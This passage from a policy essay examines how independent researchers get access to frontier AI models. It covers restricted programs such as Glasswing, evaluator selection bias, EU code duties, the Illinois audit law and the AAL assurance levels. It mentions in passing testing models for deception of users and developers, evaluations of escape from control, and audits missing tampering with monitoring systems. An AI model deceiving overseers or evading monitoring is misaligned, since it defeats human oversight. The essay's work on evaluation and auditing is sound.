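Companies have also begun to offer some models only to organizations they approve. Anthropic first offered its Mythos models through Project Glasswing, a program for technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It picked organizations whose software could cause catastrophic harm if attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

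This makes sense if the purpose is defense. Mythos is good at finding security flaws, so organizations that receive it early can fix their software before attackers get a similar model. But it leaves out safety researchers, who have no infrastructure to protect. Cleo Nardo, who wrote the post on access for third parties, had expected security to be the main obstacle for outside groups, but Anthropic chose partners based on their infrastructure, so even the best security would not have qualified a research group.

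Nationality has also affected access. Earlier in 2026, the Trump administration blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, according to NDTV Profit. One researcher negotiating for computing power asked Nardo whether signing with a European data center would make it harder to get closed models later. Nardo had no firm answer and advised outside groups against spending heavily to meet requirements that might change within months.

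OpenAI restricts some models by profession. In November it offered GPT-6 Cyber first to customers in Daybreak Red, its program for people who test security by attacking systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI said thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak overall. But some researchers complained that the limits in Daybreak Blue, the tier for defenders, put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed.

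None of these programs primarily serves people who want to find faults in the model itself. A power company may use Mythos to repair its software without asking whether Mythos deceives its users. One commenter on Nardo's post thought it "quite achievable" to get safety researchers access to Mythos and a place in future versions of Glasswing. That would add few users compared with a public release, though each new organization is another place someone could steal access from.

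### Is a gap opening between insiders and outsiders?

Nardo argued in July 2026 that AI company staff would increasingly have better models than outsiders, and that closing this gap should be one of the outside safety community's top priorities for the next 6 to 12 months. At the time, the strongest internal models were not for sale. Nardo expected outside groups to have billions of dollars to spend on AI labor, but that money would achieve much less if they could only buy old models.

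The post claimed that equal access might be worth more than ten times the staff. The forecast it used could explain that claim. If output rises in proportion to staff, outsiders whose system is three months older would need about nine times as many people to keep up in February 2029. By May 2029, the best system is forecast to speed up research 1,700-fold and the older one 84-fold, so outsiders would need 20 times as many people. If progress is slower and the two systems differ by only 20%, a three-month delay is a minor problem, and hiring is much more useful than equal access.

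The evidence from 2026 supports some of Nardo's five causes of the gap better than others.

| Cause | Nardo's expectation | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-release | The most serious cause | Only approved partners got Mythos 5.1, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public |
| Delay | Will grow as governments become more involved in releases | American officials reportedly held back new models from AISI |
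| Safeguards | A minor problem for now | Researchers complained about Claude Fable 5 and Daybreak Blue |
| Cost and rate limits | Donors could probably pay | METR raised large sums, but the standard credit grant is still $1,000 |
| Elicitation, such as fine-tuning | A minor problem | Customers can buy some fine-tuning; access to internals remains rare |

Nardo thought it plausible that the models of mid-2026 would be the last generation that almost anyone could buy. One commenter asked how companies would keep increasing their revenue if they stopped selling better models. Nardo put the chance at perhaps 10% and replied that companies might earn enough from existing models as more businesses adopted them. Another commenter suggested that companies could sell smaller models trained from the best ones and keep the largest for themselves. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra supports the first commenter's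 objection so far, although the public version refuses some cybersecurity requests.

Another person argued that most safety researchers will be outsiders when their work matters most, because only one company can be in the lead. Researchers at the other companies will then be in the same position as nonprofit researchers. Even at the leading company, managers might limit the best model to a small group. Researchers who now rely on a job at an AI company for access therefore have a selfish reason to support access for outsiders.

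The same commenter was fairly optimistic about the technical side. As models become more powerful, companies will want systems that stay safe even if an employee is a thief or a spy, and an API built to that standard could also serve outsiders. If 1,000 employees have access and the company adds 200 outsiders, the number of people who could misuse the model rises by a fifth. The risk might rise by more if outsiders have weaker security, but the company would already have built most of the protection.

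Another commenter thought that keeping new models from the public could be a step toward an eventual pause in AI development, but agreed that safety organizations should have them. Nardo's proposal is compatible with that view because it covers safety researchers and other groups that work on AI's effects, not the general public. *Third-party model access* (Nardo, 2026) lists which organizations to prioritize among its unanswered questions, along with the downsides of equal access.

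By late 2026 the gap in access was clearest in cybersecurity, where companies openly reserved their most capable tools for approved users. For ordinary research tasks, outsiders could buy models close to the frontier. The evidence is weaker for models that companies use internally and never announce, because outsiders don't know what is being withheld.

### When the company chooses its testers

Companies have good reasons to be selective, given the risks of misuse and leaks. Incompetent testers can also do harm. If a faulty test leads a team to report a dangerous ability that the model doesn't have, the company has to spend time refuting the claim, and the public may take the next warning less seriously.

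But the people best placed to judge applicants may also prefer applicants they know. A company can more easily trust an evaluator that has kept its secrets before, and a new evaluator can't build that record without access. A small example is Anthropic's credit program, where an exemption from the usage rules depends on already working with an Anthropic employee.

Selection can bias the published results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of a certain kind of conversation, and ten evaluators use methods that differ in strictness. Suppose also that their estimates follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of two percentage points. If the company keeps inviting only the three evaluators with the lowest estimates, the average of those three will be about 7.9%. The company may sincerely believe that the other seven were too harsh.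 METR has said that it has an incentive to stay on cordial terms with companies, which suggests that evaluators feel pressure to produce results that companies like.

The choice of evaluators also affects which dangers get studied. CAISI's agreements focus on national security, while Apollo, METR and their peers mostly study whether AI systems could escape control or help with catastrophic attacks. These are reasonable priorities when access is scarce, but researchers who study bad medical advice or unfair treatment of job applicants must mostly use the public product. They can measure many such faults by prompting the model, but they can't trace them to the training data or the filters that way.

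Geography also biases access. No organization outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1 at its release, and Britain regained early access to other models only after its minister lobbied for it. Ten other countries have set up institutes similar to AISI, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. A smaller country with less influence in Washington would probably find it harder to get a denial of access reversed, and models could then be released without being tested for faults in that country's languages.

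Mozilla's 2024 study mapped developers' existing programs for giving researchers access to closed models and proposed one run by an independent body. Such a body could assess proposals on their merits, include topics that a company considers unimportant, and hear appeals from rejected applicants. Researchers could also criticize a company without worrying that it would judge their next application.

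The company would still have to provide the model. If it gave the independent program only ordinary API access and kept its best access for evaluators it had chosen, it would still decide most of what outsiders could learn. The program would also need reviewers who can judge security and technical proposals, and many such people have worked at AI companies or have friends there. An independent program could sensibly begin with credits and fine-tuning, because these problems are easier to manage there than for internal records.

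### A few trusted evaluators or many?

A company can check a few organizations thoroughly, give them deep access and build a working relationship with them. METR can compare GPT-5.6 Sol with earlier models because it has tested many of them. A company would struggle to give each of fifty teams the staff time that OpenAI spent on a single METR evaluation. Nardo listed dozens of organizations that could use access, but accepted that giving it to only three to five might capture most of the benefit.

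When access is dangerous, limiting it to a few organizations also reduces the risk of leaks. If each organization has a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is 3% for three organizations but 18% for twenty. Small teams are likely to have weaker security than METR, which would raise the second figure.

Having many teams helps find faults in public models. Suppose a leading evaluator has a 60% chance of finding a particular fault, and each of twenty small teams has only a 5% chance. If the teams work independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 64%. If they all run the same popular benchmark, they may succeed or fail together, and their combined chance could be close to 5%. The benefit therefore depends on the teams having different methods, languages and concerns. Adding teams also doesn't help find a fault that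 shows only in the model's internals if none of them can see those internals.

Companies can therefore give many people access that is cheap to provide and hard to abuse, such as credits, log-probabilities and protection from bans, and give fewer people access to internal records and models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI said in November that it wanted to work with multiple assessors to build an ecosystem with "diverse expertise and approaches", ITPro reported. Its first four assessors all specialize in the safety or inner workings of AI models. Their expertise suits the questions OpenAI gave them but doesn't cover most other subjects.

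A company could reduce the risk of favoritism by reserving one of its few places for a new team each year. The new team would need training and closer supervision, but by repeating part of METR's work it could show whether METR's methods or its relationship with the company had affected the result.

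## Do laws, codes or standards require companies to give access?

None of the main American and European laws, codes or standards gives independent researchers a right to study a frontier model. The European Union's code of practice comes closest. Companies that sign it commit to having outsiders test their most capable models before release and to giving some evaluators free access afterward. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but they check whether a company follows its safety rules, and the company picks the auditor.

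### Three duties that are easy to confuse

A company that must be audited has to let someone check whether it complies with the law or its own policies. The auditor may do this by reading records and interviewing staff, without ever prompting the model.

A duty to let outside evaluators test a model gives them access to the model itself, but only if the company or a regulator selects them. A duty to take applications for access would go further, because the company would have to consider proposals from people it has never worked with, under published criteria.

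Suppose a company promises to test every model for deception. An auditor can confirm that the company ran the tests, while an evaluator with access to the model may discover something the tests missed. The three-person team from the earlier examples would probably do neither job, because it has no relationship with the company. Only a duty toward researchers who apply for access would help the team directly.

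### What the EU code requires before release

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms linked to the most advanced capabilities. The Act does not specify whether outsiders take part in the evaluation. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which companies can sign to show how they comply, is more specific in its terms on safety and security.

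The first draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice called for independent expert testing before deployment (The Decoder, *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*). There was later talk of removing the requirement, but the final version kept it, according to *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, includes the appendices that deal with outside evaluators. Before placing a model on the EU market, a company must have qualified independent evaluators assess its systemic risks. Four risks always count: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company must give the evaluators:

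- adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, log-probabilities, the chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards;
- information such as the model's standing instructions, relevant training data and past test results;
- enough time to design, debug, run and analyze their tests, with at least 20 business days given as an example that suits most risks and methods;
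- enough computing power for long runs and repeats, along with engineering support.

On paper, this covers early, deep and subsidized access, but the words "adequate" and "as appropriate" leave much of the decision to the company. Charnock and colleagues devised their access levels, AL1 to AL3, partly because the code does not define appropriate access. The 20 days are also an example rather than a fixed minimum, so a company that allows three days could still argue that this was enough for a particular test.

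One of the code's two exceptions lets a company skip outside testing if a model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on tests of general ability and of the risk in question, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The company must also have no reason to think the new model is materially riskier in other ways. This mostly exempts smaller and cheaper models. However, the company makes the comparison itself, and it may use an earlier model released before the code existed, which never had to go through the code's full assessment.

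The company can also proceed without outside evaluators if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and can't find qualified ones. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, and explain why it had no outside evaluators to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models.

These duties apply before a model goes on the market. During development, companies only have to run lighter tests, which need not involve outsiders. A company could use a model internally for months, or never release it, without having to get an outside evaluation, so the code does little about the dangers of internal use that METR described.

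### Free access after release

Measure 3.5, on monitoring models after release, comes closest in the code to creating a duty toward applicants. Companies must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They must also publish their criteria for assessing applications. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too.

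For the three-person team, this would be worth much more than a $1,000 credit grant. But each company writes its own criteria and decides how many evaluators are adequate, and rejected applicants have no appeal under the code. The team's topic could also be a problem, since the access is meant for monitoring systemic risks. A study of whether a model deceives its developer fits that purpose better than a study of whether a shop's assistant hides faults in an item.

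Measure 3.5 also protects evaluators from legal or technical retaliation for testing models or publishing their findings. They lose this protection if they deliberately disrupt the service, mishandle confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws. Under that procedure, the company cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, except in unusual cases such as when publishing would materially increase the risk. Companies may not train their models on the evaluators' prompts and answers without permission.

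This resembles the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but it protects only independent external evaluators, and a researcher who tests a model through an ordinary customer account may not count as one. The appendix on testing before release does not repeat the 30-day limit. It requires evaluators to protect any commercially confidential information they need to access, so evaluators still have to negotiate with the company over what they can publish.

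The AI Office gets more information than the public does. The code of practice by Samwald and colleagues requires companies to send the office an unredacted report on each model, except where national security law requires redactions. The report must describe the access and resources that internal and external evaluators received, so officials could notice if a company gave its own team six weeks to test a model and outsiders four days. Companies must also include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations and the evaluators' control over publication allow.

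### Who has signed, and what the Commission can do

The Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the list.

Companies must comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign the code. The Commission, which enforces the Act, treats the code as a way of meeting the Act's requirements, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that hasn't signed must show by other means that it complies. A researcher whom a company turns away has no contract to enforce but could tell the AI Office.

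In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these parts of the Act. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it needs to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

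This is a binding duty to let evaluators test a model even if the company did not choose them, and it applies to Meta as well as to the code's signatories. But the Commission decides when to use the power and whom to appoint, so researchers can't invoke it for their own projects. The Commission also needs enough skilled staff to use it. When the code came out, the chairs and vice-chairs of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which had recruited experts from leading AI companies despite having no regulation to enforce.

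### Illinois and the annual audit

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the third American state, after California and New York, to impose transparency, safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. It was the first of the three to require an independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) called the Illinois law the only AI law in the United States that requires one.

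The law began as SB 315. The version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires audits of companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From January 1, 2028, each company must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it complies. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

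The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. It can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the company may pay the auditor. The payment cannot depend on the results.

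This is deep access to records. It is less certain to include access to a model, because the law refers to "materials" and the audit is about compliance. If a company promises in its plan to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, the auditor needs the test records to check that it did. The auditor could argue that checking them properly requires repeating some tests on the model, but the company could reply that the records are enough. The company must also describe in its plan how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law sets no minimum number or length for outside tests.

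Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and information that affects security or public safety, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. Readers would therefore learn about the kind of redactions that some private contracts have kept secret. The state has weaker access rights than the AI Office. DLA Piper found that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, although the company must keep a copy while the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

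Before the governor signed the law, Capitol News Illinois reported that only the state's attorney general can enforce its penalties, which run up to $3 million per violation, and that private citizens can't sue under it. Lawmakers had moved the start date from 2027 to 2028.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, giving a model to a third party mainly for research or evaluation does not count as deploying it. A company can therefore share an unreleased model with testers without having to publish the report that must accompany a deployment. This definition could make early access easier, but it doesn't require companies to provide it.

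### California's two bills and the White House Accord

Two California bills from 2025 deal with the people who check AI systems. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given certified developers a defense against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and let the public report auditor misconduct.

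Neither bill would require developers to give researchers access. SB 813 would give companies a reason to accept scrutiny from a certifier, and AB 1405 would regulate auditors whom others had already hired. DLA Piper describes Illinois as the only state with an audit duty, which means that neither bill had created one by July 2026.

The White House Accord is broader but has no legal force. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported. The accord comes closest to a duty to be audited, but a company that ignored it would face only political and public pressure. It may have encouraged OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors, but it gave them no basis for demanding more.

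| Instrument | Duty | Early | Deep | Subsidized | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, before release | Chosen evaluators test the model | Before sale, not before internal use | Internals and fewest safeguards, "as appropriate" | Computing power and engineering support | Signatories, as a way to comply with the AI Act |
| EU code, after release | Some applicants test the model | No | Raw reasoning; fewest safeguards | Free use of the model | The same |
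| Commission's powers | Evaluators chosen by the Commission test the model | No fixed point | API, other technical means, source code | Not for researchers' own projects | Law, with fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit | No | Company records | No | Law, audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None to admit researchers | No | No | No | Bills |
| White House Accord | External auditor | No | No stated minimum | No | Voluntary |

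### AEF-1 and the four assurance levels

Private standards are meant to define what laws leave vague. AEF-1, which Conrad Stosz and colleagues published in 2025, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. One condition, which Charnock and colleagues quote, is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". How much access is sufficient therefore depends on what is being evaluated. An API may be enough to count a released product's wrong answers, but an evaluator checking whether a company really removed a model's knowledge of pathogens could cite this condition to ask for fine-tuning access.

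The standard does not list which kinds of access each question needs, so the company and the evaluator still have to agree on what is enough. But it gives them a common starting point, which can shorten the negotiation. This matters to a team with only a few days to test. An evaluator can also cite the standard when it declines a job or reports that its access was too limited.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Higher levels require more access. These levels are different from AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator receives. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

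| Level | Duration | What the auditor gets | What the audit can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with raw reasoning, log-probabilities and the option to turn off filters; some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Several months or more | Partial access to internals; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; interviews across the company | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
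| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models' internals, training data and safety-related messages; authority to examine any system or decision | Tampering with the monitoring systems; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams; tamper-evident records; unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

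At AAL-1, auditors largely rely on what the company tells them about how it works. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's tests, check that the model they examined is the one customers use, and review the company's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. At AAL-3, they follow major decisions as the company makes them. AAL-4 audits are meant to detect deception even by a determined company, and might one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

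*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, it described AAL-1 as achievable and projected that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026, given enough investment. The two higher levels were not yet feasible.

Existing arrangements differ widely when compared against these levels. METR's work inside Anthropic shares important features with AAL-2, including access to internal records and conversations with staff. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was closer to AAL-1. AAL-3 requires the money to come from someone other than the audited company, whereas Illinois accepts payment by the company. Anthropic's direct payment to Accenture would therefore not qualify for AAL-3, however much access Accenture received.

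No company has to meet either standard unless a contract or law adopts it. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that governments require audits from companies that want to sell to them. That would give companies a strong commercial reason to be audited without forcing every developer to take part.

### Should access be compulsory?

Voluntary access lasts only as long as the company is willing to give it. Anthropic did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, and OpenAI's November agreements gave assessors less than its chief executive had promised. A company can also reward favorable evaluators with access to its next model, which gives them a reason to be lenient. A legal duty to provide access would weaken that incentive only if the law also limited the company's control over who does the testing. Under the Illinois law, auditors still have a reason to be lenient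 if they want next year's contract.

Opponents of fixed rules can point out that some of the best access came without them. No American law required Anthropic to give METR roughly the access its own risk assessors get. If the law required only an annual check of documents, a company might do only that. *Frontier AI Auditing* supports mandatory elements but warns that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise". That risk is a good reason to make a rule demanding, but a weaker reason to have no rule, because companies can always offer more than the law requires. Anthropic, for example, gave METR this access more than a year after signing the EU code.

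The supply of evaluators is a more serious constraint. The chairs of the code's safety chapter expected about 5 to 15 companies to fall under its rules on systemic risk. If ten companies each released four major models a year and needed a separate outside evaluation for each of the code's four named risks, that would make 160 evaluations a year. At 20 business days each, about 15 teams would have to work on them for 220 days a year, with no time left to develop new tests. Even METR already struggles to hire enough researchers. Money is less of an obstacle, since ten AAL-2 audits might cost little more than $10 million.

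The EU code lets a company proceed with a release if it can't find a qualified evaluator, so a shortage of evaluators would weaken the duty to use one. Illinois requires an audit every year, so a shortage there could push companies toward large consulting firms that have many staff but little experience with frontier models. To guard against this, the law requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but it sets no minimum number of experts for an audit.

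Mandatory audits could also increase the supply of auditors. An evaluation firm can hire with more confidence if it knows that several companies must buy an audit each year. Rapid growth could lower quality, so *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends accrediting auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the body that oversees American financial auditors. It also suggests that auditors draw unfavorable conclusions when a company withholds evidence without a good reason. Companies would then risk a worse audit by refusing access, even where no law requires them to give it.

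Rules about technical access will become outdated faster than rules about independence. The EU code's drafters recommended reviewing it about every two years, but a company can release several major models in that time. A law could therefore set the terms that change slowly, such as protection from retaliation, the right to disclose redactions and limits on the company's choice of evaluator. It could leave the list of required model versions and internal data to a standard that experts update more often. Congress may have a chance to choose this design. DLA Piper cites a bipartisan discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", as a sign that independent audits are being considered beyond Illinois.
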